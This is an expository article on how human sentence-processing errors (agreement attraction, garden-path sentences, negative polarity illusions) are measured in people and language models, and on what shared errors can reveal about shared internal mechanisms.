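# Using human-like sentence-processing errors to infer what language models compute internally

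## Three kinds of sentence that mislead readers, and how the mistakes are measured

Psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people produce and understand language, gets much of its evidence from mistakes. A correct understanding of a sentence reveals little about how the reader reached it, because many procedures would lead to the right answer. Fewer procedures would lead to a mistake on one sentence but not on another that differs from it by a single letter, so a mistake like this narrows down which procedure the reader could be using.

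A language model is a network that learns from large amounts of text to assign probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) given the preceding text. For about ten years, researchers have tested these networks on sentences that psycholinguists wrote for people, and the networks often go wrong in the same places as people do. It is harder to determine whether they go wrong for the same reasons. That requires some familiarity with the sentences, the ways of measuring mistakes, and psycholinguists' existing explanations of why human readers make them.

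### The three errors

English verbs agree in number with their subjects. "The key to the cabinets were rusty" is ungrammatical because the subject is "key", so the verb should be "was", but many readers accept it. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) points out that readers are more likely to object to "The key to the cabinet were rusty", although the two sentences are equally ungrammatical. This is called agreement attraction, the tendency to accept or produce a verb that agrees with a noun other than its subject. The interfering noun, here "cabinets", is called the attractor. *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) illustrates the error in speech with a line based on a remark by Ronald Reagan, in which "the sheer weight of all these figures" is followed by "make" instead of "makes".

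A garden-path sentence is one whose opening invites a reading that a later word rules out. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers take "the deer" as the object of "hunted", which leaves "ran" without a subject. The sentence is grammatical because "hunted" doesn't need an object. On the only grammatical reading, the man was hunting something unspecified and the deer ran. The word that rules out the other reading, here "ran", is called the disambiguating word. Readers slow down at it, and some finish the sentence still believing that the man hunted the deer. A comma after "hunted" removes the difficulty.

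The third error involves negative polarity items (NPIs), words such as "ever" and "any" that are acceptable only in certain contexts, such as under negation. For example, "ever" is acceptable in "No student has ever been to Antarctica" but not in "The student has ever been to Antarctica". The word that makes an NPI acceptable, called its licensor, must be in the right position. In "The authors that no critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment", the word "no" is inside the relative clause, so it cannot license "ever" in the main clause. Yet English speakers partly accept this sentence, an error called the NPI illusion. When they have to judge quickly, they rate it above the same sentence with "the critics", which contains no negative word, and they also read "ever" faster in the version with "no critics".

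The negative polarity illusion is more fragile than agreement attraction. In *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions*, Zhang and Gibson (2026) did not find it for this form of the sentence in six experiments with no time limit. It also doesn't appear when the negation inside the relative clause is "did not". Some researchers explain the illusion by memory, and others by pragmatic inference.

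People accept something ungrammatical in the cabinets and critics examples, but they stumble over a grammatical sentence in the deer example.

### Catching the error in people

The oldest method for measuring agreement attraction is sentence completion. A participant hears "The key to the cabinets", repeats it and finishes the sentence. In the figures that Wagers and colleagues cite, speakers wrongly continue with a plural verb 13% of the time on average. The error rate is only about 3% after "The keys to the cabinet", where the subject is plural and the attractor singular, and any explanation of agreement attraction has to account for this difference.

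Speeded judgments measure which sentences people accept. In one experiment by Wagers and colleagues, 16 participants saw sentences one word at a time, at 300 milliseconds a word, and then had two seconds to say whether each one was acceptable. They accepted 25% of the ungrammatical sentences when the attractor was singular ("cabinet") and 55% when it was plural ("cabinets"). The attractor made almost no difference for grammatical sentences (93% against 91%).

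Participants judge a sentence after reading it, but self-paced reading measures them while they read. The participant sees a row of dashes, and each press of the space bar uncovers one word and covers the previous one. The interval between presses is the reading time for that word. Eye-tracking allows more natural reading and times how long the eyes rest on each word. Self-paced reading has two weaknesses. Difficulty with a word often shows up a word or two late, and reading times also respond to factors unrelated to the error under study. In a simple experiment without attractors, Wagers and colleagues found that readers spent 480 milliseconds on the word after a plural noun and 417 on the word after a singular one. A plural attractor can therefore slow people down just by being plural.

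Experimenters therefore use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the property being tested, and interpret the difference in reading time between them instead of the raw times.

### Catching it in a language model

One way to test a language model, similar to sentence completion, is to give it "The key to the cabinets" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "was" and "were". If "were" is more probable, that counts as an error.

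The other way is closer to reading, and uses surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A word with a probability of 0.02, or one in fifty, has a surprisal of log₂ 50, which is about 5.6 bits. A word that was certain to come has a surprisal of zero. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so surprisal has no upper limit.

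Suppose a model gives "were" a probability of 0.02 after "The key to the cabinet" and 0.08 after "The key to the cabinets". The surprisal of "were" falls from 5.6 bits to 3.6, an attraction effect of two bits. If "was" is still more probable than "were" in both contexts, comparing the two verb forms shows no error, so the two measures can give different results for the same model.

The logarithm can also make a symmetrical shift in probability look one-sided. Suppose the extra 0.06 for "were" came entirely from "was", which dropped from 0.50 to 0.44. The surprisal of "was" then rises by less than 0.2 bits. Measured in bits, the effect is large for the ungrammatical verb and close to zero for the grammatical one. People show a one-sided pattern too, and a good deal of theory is based on it.

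Models assign probabilities to tokens, which are not always whole words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that psycholinguists still use heavily, splits "don't" into "don" and "'t". When a verb is split into several tokens, von der Malsburg and Padó follow the usual practice of adding up the surprisals of the pieces, which works because the logarithm of a product is a sum. In *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) think that researchers treat this step too casually. Token boundaries come from a compression algorithm and have no linguistic basis. Many tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, so a name at the start of a string and the same name later on become different units. Kiegeland and colleagues recommend choosing the unit of analysis first and then converting the model's probabilities to it. This matters little for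 "was" and "were", because tokenizers rarely split such frequent words.

### From bits to milliseconds

Comparing a model with a reader requires a linking hypothesis, an assumption that connects a quantity in the model, such as surprisal, to a human measure, such as reading time. The standard hypothesis is that reading time rises linearly with surprisal, so each extra bit adds the same number of milliseconds. Hale (2001) proposed surprisal as a measure of reading difficulty in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*. Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, gave a reason why difficulty should depend on surprisal rather than some other function of probability.

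Levy's argument treats understanding half a sentence as holding a probability distribution over all the complete structures that the sentence might turn out to have. Each new word forces an update, and the difficulty of the word is the size of that update. As a measure of size he uses relative entropy, which sums, over all structures T,

P_new(T) × log [P_new(T) / P_old(T)]

A new word rules out every structure that is incompatible with it. The probability of each remaining structure rises by the same factor, which is one divided by the probability of the word in its context. Because this factor is the same for all of them, the sum reduces to the logarithm of the factor, which is the word's surprisal. If the structures in which "ran" comes next have a total probability of 0.02, then "ran" rules out the other 0.98, the probability of each remaining structure rises fiftyfold, and the surprisal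 is 5.6 bits.

On this theory, the structures in a reader's head affect difficulty only through the word probabilities they produce. Levy therefore calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck". This matters for inferring mechanisms because two systems with different internal representations but the same word probabilities predict the same reading times.

If reading time rises linearly with surprisal, it depends on the logarithm of a word's probability, so an increase from 0.05 to 0.1 should help as much as one from 0.5 to 1, as the review *Prediction in reading* explains. A serious alternative is that prediction simply gives readers a head start on likely words. Reading time should then fall in proportion to probability itself, and differences among improbable words should hardly matter. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability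 on reading time*, tested the alternatives on six English datasets with more than 2.2 million data points. They used a statistical method that could have found any of the proposed curves, and the logarithmic one fit best. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) also found a linear relation between surprisal and how long readers' eyes stay on a word.

Some studies find a flatter curve than the linear link predicts, and others find a steeper one. Shain and colleagues attribute the disagreement to method. Some experiments, for instance, estimate a word's probability by asking people to guess it, and no feasible number of guesses can separate a probability of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, the range where the rival curves differ. That criticism seems fair. Still, GPT-2 small predicted reading times better than GPT-3, a model more than a thousand times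 its size, so a model that predicts text better is not necessarily a better stand-in for a reader. The evidence also comes from ordinary running text, in which sentences like the one about the deer are rare.

### Two explanations of agreement attraction

The fullest test of when attraction occurs in reading is the third experiment of Wagers and colleagues, with 60 participants and 48 sets of sentences. It crossed the number of the subject, the number of the attractor and the grammaticality of the verb, which makes eight conditions. The sentences contained relative clauses, so the attractor came before the subject and did not stand between it and the verb:

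| Subject | Attractor | Grammatical verb | Ungrammatical verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | The driver who the runner waves to… | The driver who the runner wave to… |
| singular | plural | The drivers who the runner waves to… | The drivers who the runner wave to… |
| plural | singular | The driver who the runners wave to… | The driver who the runners waves to… |
| plural | plural | The drivers who the runners wave to… | The drivers who the runners waves to… |

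Attraction appeared only when the subject was singular and the verb was ungrammatical. In those sentences, a plural attractor reduced the slowdown from the wrong verb by 50 milliseconds, two words after the verb. The attractor had no reliable effect on that slowdown when the subject was plural, or on reading times in grammatical sentences.

Two further experiments found the same pattern in sentences of the "key to the cabinets" type, using only singular subjects. (Von der Malsburg and Padó describe one of these as having all eight conditions, but the original has four.) In the version closest to the cabinets sentence, reading time on the word after an ungrammatical verb was 416 milliseconds with a singular attractor and 358 with a plural one. After a grammatical verb, the times were 314 and 321, a difference well within the noise.

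Wagers and colleagues explain this by cue-based retrieval, a theory that readers find an earlier word in memory by its features and so can mistakenly retrieve one that only partly matches. In "The key to the cabinets were rusty", the reader stores "key" as a singular subject and "cabinets" as a plural non-subject. On reaching "were", the reader searches memory for its subject with two cues, *subject* and *plural*. "Key" matches the first cue and "cabinets" the second. According to *Semantic Attraction in Sentence Comprehension* (Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg, 2022), both nouns then receive the same activation, and random noise determines which one the reader retrieves. If the reader retrieves "cabinets", the verb seems correct.

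Keshev, Cartner and colleagues (2026) give a separate explanation for the speed-up in *Representation distortion contributes to agreement attraction in comprehension*. They treat retrieval as a noisy race between candidate nouns, which ends when the fastest one finishes. A race between two closely matched nouns ends sooner, on average, than a race with one clear favourite, because either noun may be fast. With "cabinet" in place of "cabinets", there is no second close competitor, so readers are slower.

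When the verb changes to "was", the cues become *subject* and *singular*. "Key" matches both and the attractor matches neither, so the attractor has no influence. The theory therefore predicts attraction only in ungrammatical sentences. The difference between singular and plural attractors is harder to explain. In "The keys to the cabinet was rusty", each noun again matches one cue, so the standard version predicts attraction that people mostly do not show. Wagers and colleagues address this by assuming that only plural is an active feature in memory and singular is its absence, so "was" supplies no number cue for "cabinet" to match. They also leave open the possibility that readers search memory only after noticing that the verb is not the one they expected.

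The rival account is that the reader looks up the right noun at the verb but has already stored the subject's number wrongly. In one version, the plural feature of "cabinets" moves up the sentence structure and overwrites the number of the whole phrase "the key to the cabinets". In another, a phrase's number lies on a scale from clearly singular to clearly plural, and a plural noun inside the phrase shifts it towards plural.

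If faulty storage fully explained the error, readers who had wrongly stored the subject as plural should accept "were" and balk at "was" about equally often. Wagers and colleagues looked for the difficulty with "was" in six experiments and did not find it convincingly in any of them, which they took as strong evidence against faulty storage. The relative-clause result also counts against the overwriting version, since "drivers" is not part of the phrase "the runner" and its plural marking could not easily spread there.

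The argument has since weakened. Keshev and colleagues review work suggesting that people in judgment tasks lean towards answering "acceptable", and that the missing effect on grammatical sentences appears once experimenters neutralise that bias. In reading, the effect appears when participants expect to judge grammaticality. The two explanations also predict different misreadings. If readers retrieved "cabinets", they should believe that the cabinets were rusty, whereas if they stored "key" as plural, they should believe that there were several keys. The evidence so far favours the second explanation.

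But faulty representation of number cannot be the only source of attraction either. Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg found that meaning has a similar effect. People are more likely to accept "cuts" after "The drawer with the knife" than after "The drawer with the handle", even though drawers don't cut anything and every noun is singular. Retrieval by features predicts this effect, which a theory about number cannot explain. It seems most plausible at present that both processes contribute, but nobody has established how much each does.

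### One structure or several

Garden-path sentences raise a different question, which is how many structures a reader considers at once. On serial theories, the reader considers only one. The reader takes "the deer" as the object of "hunted", reaches "ran", finds no place for it, and has to replace the failed structure in a separate step called reanalysis. On this account, the garden-path effect is the time reanalysis takes, measured as the extra reading time at the disambiguating word compared with an unambiguous version of the sentence.

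On parallel theories the reader has both structures from "deer" onwards and weighs them unequally. "Ran" eliminates the favourite, and the slowdown reflects how much probability went with it. Nothing needs rebuilding, because the right structure was there all along. (Intermediate theories keep a handful of structures and need reanalysis only when the right one has dropped out.)

Hale showed that the parallel account can at least predict where the difficulty occurs. He wrote a small grammar, took the probabilities of its main rules from a sample of parsed newspaper text, and ran it on the best-known garden-path sentence, "The horse raced past the barn fell". "Raced" looks like the main verb until "fell" shows that the sentence means "The horse that was raced past the barn fell". Surprisal was 5.9 bits at "fell" and no more than one bit at any earlier word. He also compared "the banker told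 about the buy-back resigned" with a version that has "who was" before "told", which blocks the misreading. The added words lowered surprisal at "resigned" from 6.7 bits to 5.9. That 0.8-bit difference is also a garden-path effect, measured in bits rather than the milliseconds used for human readers.

Both theories predict a slowdown at the same word, so its presence can't distinguish them, but its size might. If surprisal accounts for all of the extra reading time, reanalysis isn't needed to explain it. If surprisal leaves much of that time unexplained, some further process looks likely. Surprisal from current language models predicts a much smaller slowdown than human readers show. But Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, suggest that this may be because the models' probabilities differ from those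 of human readers, in which case the shortfall isn't evidence for reanalysis.

### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens and assigns each one a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small and many more in larger models. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

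Most of the processing in a layer handles each position separately, but attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A head computes a query from the current position, compares it with a label computed from each earlier position, and copies the most information from the positions that match best. This clearly resembles cue-based retrieval, and several researchers have taken the resemblance seriously.

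In the human theory, the plural cue that starts the search comes from the verb. But a transformer computes the probability of "were" at the position of the previous word, "cabinets", before "were" has entered the network. Whatever makes "were" more probable after "The key to the cabinets" must therefore happen without a cue from the verb. In this respect, the model is more like a speaker completing the sentence than a reader checking it.

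In the models discussed here, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the states at earlier positions don't change as later words arrive. When "ran" follows "While the man hunted the deer", the network cannot revise its vectors at "deer". Anything resembling reanalysis has to happen at "ran" or later, in new states that draw on the old ones. This is useful to researchers because the state at "deer" reflects what the network had computed by that point, without any influence from later words. Researchers can read that state with a probe or swap it for the state from another sentence.

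## When a shared mistake is evidence of a shared mechanism

Researchers who find a human error in a language model often reason like this:

1. People make error E because of mechanism M.
2. The model makes error E.
3. So the model probably has mechanism M.

For agreement attraction, the error is accepting "The key to the cabinets were rusty", and the mechanism might be cue-based retrieval. Some researchers instead draw conclusions about people from models, as the psycholinguist Dario Paape does for the negative polarity illusion.

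Without the word "probably", the conclusion doesn't follow, because something other than M could produce E in the model. Drawing it anyway is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find this fallacy in research that compares neural networks with people. They argue that a model that works as people do should match human data, but a match doesn't establish that the model works as people do. They illustrate this with two clocks that look alike and show the same time, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Someone who has opened only the clock with the microchip would be wrong to conclude that the other one also contains a chip.

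Guest and Martin also accuse the field of inconsistency. Researchers count a network's match with human data as evidence that it works like a person. But when a network labels a subtly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, most say the network needs some adjustment, and few conclude that it doesn't work like a person.

Inferring a shared mechanism from a shared error also depends on knowing what causes the error in people, which is uncertain for agreement attraction. Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, point out that each main explanation rests on different evidence. Retrieval explains why attraction mostly affects ungrammatical sentences. The theory that a plural feature moves up the sentence structure explains why attractors have more influence when they are structurally closer to the verb. A third theory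 explains why speakers use more plural verbs with a singular noun like "gang" when they are thinking of its members separately. No theory covers all of these findings, so a model that reproduces one of them could share any of several proposed human mechanisms, or none.

Still, a lot of ordinary scientific reasoning has the same logical form. Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation has it too, though they doubt that the field has good enough explanations to choose from yet. Inferring M from the error is reasonable if M predicts the error much better than the alternatives do.

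### Why errors reveal more than right answers

*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) mentions that there are scores of algorithms for sorting a list of numbers. They all produce the same sorted list, so the result doesn't show which one was used. But different algorithms can leave different lists if they are stopped halfway. Selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and puts it next, leaves the smallest numbers in order at the front. Bubble sort, which repeatedly passes through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, leaves the largest numbers in order at the end. Both half-sorted lists are wrong, but the way each one is wrong identifies the algorithm.

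You could also tell the clocks apart by how they fail. A clockwork clock stops when nobody winds it, while a digital clock goes blank when its battery dies. But an error that every plausible procedure would produce is no better evidence of which one was used than a right answer is.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system like this. The computational level is the problem the system solves, which here is putting numbers in order. The algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, such as those of bubble sort. The implementational level is the physical machinery, such as a chip or a person with a pack of numbered cards. When a person reads, the problem is to work out what a sentence means and what is likely to come next. Cue-based retrieval is a proposal about the algorithm, and the physical machinery is neurons.

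A match between surprisal and reading times mostly supports claims at the computational level. Yoshida and colleagues note that surprisal theory doesn't specify how a reader arrives at a word's probability. Behaviour can support a claim about the algorithm if few algorithms would produce the same pattern of errors. It can't show how the algorithm is implemented, because the same algorithm can run on different hardware.

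Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that people and transformers share the goal of predicting the next word but use different algorithms. On the standard account of attraction, people search a memory of limited capacity, whereas a transformer's attention heads can draw on the entire preceding text. Whether this difference affects behaviour has to be tested, and the answer may vary with the kind of sentence.

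In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) say that most psycholinguists want to know about the algorithm. They compare surprisal theory to a 1960s theory that a sentence is harder to understand the more grammatical transformations it involves. Both theories tie a general measure of difficulty to a general measure of complexity, and psycholinguists now treat the older one as a cautionary tale. They add that predictability affects a language model only through probabilities but may affect people in other ways as well.

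*surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) argues that a model's algorithm matters even if surprisal theory was only meant as a computational-level theory, since researchers who choose a model because its surprisals fit human data have thereby chosen a particular algorithm. This seems right. GPT-2 small predicts reading times better than GPT-3, and anyone who prefers it for that reason should want to know what it computes differently.

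### How much a match should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way of measuring the strength of the evidence. If M and some rival explanation are the two candidates, then

odds on M after the finding = odds on M before × P(finding | M) / P(finding | rival)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A finding that is equally probable under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and should not shift belief toward either.

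Suppose that a model either does something like cue-based retrieval or follows a surface rule, "any recent plural noun favours a plural verb". All the probabilities in this table are invented:

| Finding in the model | If retrieval | If surface rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "were" is less surprising after "The key to the cabinets" than after "The key to the cabinet" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| "was" is equally surprising after "The keys to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
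| "wave" is less surprising after "The drivers who the runner" than after "The driver who the runner" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| "cuts" is less surprising after "The drawer with the knife" than after "The drawer with the handle" | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 |

Both explanations predict the first finding, the basic attraction effect, so someone who began at 50% confidence in retrieval should move only to 51%. The other findings distinguish the explanations better. After "The keys to the cabinets", the surface rule counts two plural nouns, so it predicts that "was" will be more surprising than after "The keys to the cabinet". Retrieval predicts no difference if only plural is an active feature in memory, as Wagers and colleagues assume. In the third row, the plural noun comes before the subject, so it is less recent than the subject. The fourth row contains no plural noun.

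The product of the four ratios is about 44, which raises a starting probability of 50% to 98% and a sceptic's 10% to 83%.

Real evidence is usually weaker than this. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent under each explanation, which is doubtful for similar sentences tested on the same model. The total also compares retrieval with only one rival explanation. If the rival is instead a surface rule combined with knowledge that "knife" and "cuts" tend to occur together, the fourth finding is as likely under the rival as under retrieval, and the total falls from 44 to about 6.

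Missing effects are also evidence. If the model showed no attraction in the relative clause, the third ratio would be 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the total would be about 7. This is why von der Malsburg and Padó want any account of attraction to explain the whole pattern of present and absent effects, a standard that none of their eleven transformers met on relative clauses. They accept that some of the "absent" effects in people may just be small, but think the directions and relative sizes of the effects are well established.

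### Other ways to arrive at the same mistake

People sometimes write "the key to the cabinets are", and a model that predicts their writing well should learn to predict this error too. Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that transformers might show attraction only because their training text contains such errors, but leave analyzing that text to future work.

A model could learn an attraction effect from rare errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that writers use "were" once in a thousand times after "The key to the cabinet" and four times in a thousand after "The key to the cabinets". A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would show an attraction effect of two bits, because surprisal effects depend on the ratio of the two probabilities. So a low count of agreement errors in a corpus would not rule out imitation. Researchers would have to compare how often writers make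 the error with and without a plural attractor.

If models make attraction errors by imitating errors in their training text, attraction should be strongest in the constructions that writers most often get wrong, and should disappear from a model trained on text without those errors. A shared mechanism should produce attraction even in that model. Imitation would also lead models trained on the same text to make similar errors. Von der Malsburg and Padó think this could explain why models from the same family resembled each other more than models from different families did.

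Arehalli and Linzen trained LSTMs on Wikipedia, news articles or both. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The size and the genre of the corpus both changed the pattern of agreement errors. This doesn't show that the networks were copying errors from their training text, because genres also differ in vocabulary and sentence structure.

Imitation is a less plausible explanation for garden-path effects, because a sentence like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is grammatical, and the text doesn't record that readers stumble over it. But linguistics textbooks discuss famous examples such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", so a test should use new sentences.

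There may also be no clear distinction between imitating people and sharing their mechanisms. Jake Russin, a researcher at Brown University, told The Brown Daily Herald (2026) that models trained to predict human language are "implicitly incentivized to mimic human cognitive processes". The most efficient way to predict people's errors might be to compute something close to what causes them. In that case, learning to imitate people would have given the model a shared mechanism, but confirming this would require examining the network's internal computations.

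Another possible cause of a shared error is that people and models know the same facts about words. GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵, roughly 64 times lower than the 2⁻⁴⁹ it gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old". Futrell and Mahowald, who report the example, attribute the difference to word frequency, which affects human readers too. In the deer sentence, both a reader and a model might expect "the deer" to be the object of "hunted" because people often hunt deer, even if the two analyse sentences differently. The error should then weaken when experimenters substitute words that rarely go together. If people and models share a mechanism that works on sentence structure, some of the error should remain even in grammatical nonsense like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously".

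A surface rule, like the one about recent plurals, should cause errors wherever its cue appears, including in sentences that people get right. One experiment counts against the simplest rules of this kind. Ahuja and colleagues, whose work Futrell and Mahowald describe, trained networks on English-like text in which the subject was always next to its verb, so agreeing with the nearest noun would have worked as well as agreeing with the subject. When the networks then had to continue sentences like "The key to the cabinets", they preferred "is", which agrees with the subject. This is good evidence that they had learned something about structure. But an attraction effect in surprisal requires only that a nearby plural noun raise the probability of the wrong verb, which can happen even when the network prefers the right one.

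Finally, people and models may match only because of how each is measured. If both show attraction only in ungrammatical sentences, the pattern could come from a bias towards answering "acceptable" in people and from the logarithm in surprisal in models. A fairer test would neutralise the bias in people, examine the model's probabilities as well as its surprisals, and check whether the two patterns still match.

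### Are language models useful models of people?

Futrell and Mahowald's article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 25 commentaries, many of them critical. It describes language models as "model systems" that can suggest how a brain might learn and process language, but do not replace linguistic theory. The precedent comes from research on vision. When engineers built networks to recognise objects in photographs, the early layers developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex, and later layers came to resemble later stages of visual processing.

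Futrell and Mahowald explain this success with Cao and Yamins's principle that a problem with many competing constraints has few solutions. Unlike sorting, which is easy and can be done in many ways, using language is hard, so brains and transformers may have converged on similar methods.

That argument is more convincing for language as a whole than for any one part of it. Many methods would get a verb's number right most of the time. Von der Malsburg and Padó also found that transformers behave differently from one another on agreement in relative clauses, so the models can't all have converged on the human method.

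*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) rejects the whole project, calling the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and analyse strings of words. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings can still learn the structure behind them, just as children learn grammar from sound.

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) makes a more specific criticism, about artificial languages with rules that no human language has. Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments by Kallini and colleagues in which models with GPT-2's architecture learned real English faster than altered versions of it. In one version, an agreement marker had to appear exactly four tokens away from the verb. Bowers and Mitchell reply that the models learned several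 of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. The hardest was randomly shuffled words, so it had no word order to learn. Another shuffled sentences of each length in a different way, so the model in effect had to learn many languages at once. Bowers and Mitchell conclude that the models lack the innate biases that help children learn a language, and note that models need vastly more text than children do.

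If they are right, language models are poor models of how children learn. The models could still process sentences as adults do, since two learners can reach the same procedure by different routes. But the finding is a reason to start with lower odds of a shared mechanism, and so to require a higher likelihood ratio before inferring one.

Using models as a source of hypotheses is easier to defend. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that a mechanism found inside a model is only a candidate explanation of anything outside it, because the model may have learned to predict its data by a different process from the one that generated them. Researchers therefore need to derive predictions from the mechanism and test them in new experiments, preferably without using the model. Futrell and Mahowald cite a case where this worked. Lakretz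 and colleagues' findings about how neural networks represent grammatical number led to new predictions about human performance that turned out to be correct. A successful prediction is better evidence than a match discovered afterwards, because nobody could have picked the model for fitting data that did not yet exist.

### When the errors differ

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) draws the opposite inference from Guest and Martin's logic: a network that doesn't behave like people is not a good model of cognition. The argument has a valid form: if the model had mechanism M, it would make error E; it doesn't make E; so it doesn't have M. But the first premise holds only if the model also resembles people in other relevant ways and the linking hypothesis is correct. If the model doesn't make E, either of those assumptions could be false, rather than the assumption that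 it has M.

For example, when surprisal underpredicts how much garden-path sentences slow human readers, either the models' probabilities or surprisal theory could be wrong. Yoshida and colleagues explored the first possibility by fine-tuning GPT-2 on human reading times, which brought its predictions closer to the human slowdown. This result led them to ask what evidence could falsify surprisal theory if researchers can always blame the probabilities.

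Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call a related mistake auxiliary oversight. An evaluator sees a model fail and concludes that it lacks an ability, when something incidental to the ability caused the failure. Similarly, a model that does not make a human error may still share the mechanism behind it, because something incidental may have prevented the error.

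Memory is the most obvious incidental difference. A person and a transformer might both look for a subject by matching features, but the transformer might keep a more accurate record of which noun was the subject and so confuse it with other nouns less often. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) argues that mainstream models have become less and less useful for studying human prediction, and proposes the remedy in its title.

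A better memory can reverse what a missing error implies. In the invented table, a model that does retrieval has a 0.95 chance of showing the basic attraction effect, and one that follows the surface rule has a 0.90 chance. A missing effect therefore shifts the odds two to one against retrieval (0.05 against 0.10). If a cleaner memory lowers the retrieval model's chance to 0.5, a missing effect instead favours retrieval by five to one (0.5 against 0.10), because the surface rule would still usually produce the error.

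## Word-probability experiments on agreement attraction

In 2016, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg trained LSTMs to read Wikipedia sentences up to a verb and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. For instance, the verb should be singular after "the ratio of men who survive to the women and children who survive", because the subject is "ratio". The networks were wrong less than 1% of the time overall, but more often when nouns of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. Linzen and colleagues concluded that networks needed direct training on verb number to learn agreement well enough, because training on word prediction alone was not sufficient. Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues showed that a better-trained LSTM could learn agreement from word prediction alone, and could apply it to meaningless sentences in the style of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously".

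So networks made attraction errors, and researchers turned to whether those errors depend on the same properties of a sentence as human errors do.

### Attractors inside relative clauses

The first detailed comparison used a human experiment from 1992, in which Bock and Cutting asked people to complete sentences that began in one of these ways:

- The demo tape from the popular rock singers…
- The demo tape that promoted the rock singers…

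In both examples, the subject is "tape" and the attractor is "singers". "From the popular rock singers" is a prepositional phrase, while "that promoted the rock singers" is a relative clause, which has its own verb. People made somewhat fewer agreement errors after relative clauses, even though these are more complex. The usual explanation is that people build a hierarchical structure for the sentence, and that the extra structure around a clause reduces interference from the nouns inside it.

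In *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, Linzen and Leonard (2018) gave Bock and Cutting's sentences to 384 people and to LSTMs trained in the same way as the 2016 networks. The people read the beginning of each sentence and chose between "is" and "are". Both made more errors when there was an attractor, and both had most trouble with a singular subject and a plural attractor. But the networks made many more errors when the attractor was in a relative clause, while people made slightly fewer. The human difference is not very secure, because it was reliable in only one of the three versions of the task, though it also appeared in the pooled data for singular subjects. The networks would still differ from people even if people found the two constructions equally hard.

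To find out why, Linzen and Leonard tested the networks on relative clauses of different lengths: "The lion that the tigers", "The lion that the hungry tigers" and "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers". The next verb belongs to "tigers", which is always the last word, so the length of the clause should not matter. But the networks favoured a singular verb more as the clause got longer, as if the verb belonged to "lion". When the clause ended with "ate", so that the next verb belonged to "lion", "tigers" interfered less in longer clauses. Both results suggest that the networks had learned a rule of thumb that relative clauses are short, so after enough words they behaved as if the clause had ended.

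A rule like this can match human behaviour by accident. In "The bird that ate the worms near the trees", a plural "worms" misled people, but a plural "trees" had no significant effect. The networks also made many more errors with a plural "worms" than with a plural "trees". Linzen and Leonard then swapped the two phrases, giving "The bird near the trees that eats the worms". The networks' error rate more than doubled, and "trees" still had no effect on them, although it was now closer to the subject. Linzen and Leonard infer that people are misled by nouns close to the subject, whereas the networks err on nouns inside relative clauses. In the original sentence "worms" has both properties, so it misled people and networks for different reasons.

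Linzen and Leonard excluded from their training data every case in which the verb to be predicted disagreed with its subject. Their networks still made attraction errors, which suggests that networks don't merely imitate human errors in the training data.

### Six human experiments at once

These networks had learned only to classify verbs as singular or plural, a task people don't practise. *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All Agreement Attraction Effects* (Arehalli and Linzen, 2020) compared LSTMs that predict words with six human experiments. The LSTMs reproduced the main human result in three of the six. Arehalli and Linzen published a longer version in 2024 that added GPT-2 small.

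Four of the experiments measured how often people produce a singular or plural verb, so Arehalli and Linzen had to turn probabilities into rates. They took the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" and ignored all other words. When "is" is correct, this gives

error rate = P(are) / [P(is) + P(are)]

If a model gives the correct verb "is" a probability of 0.08 and "are" 0.02, its error rate is 20%. The older method, which only checks which verb is more probable, would count no error. For the two reading experiments, the measure was surprisal.

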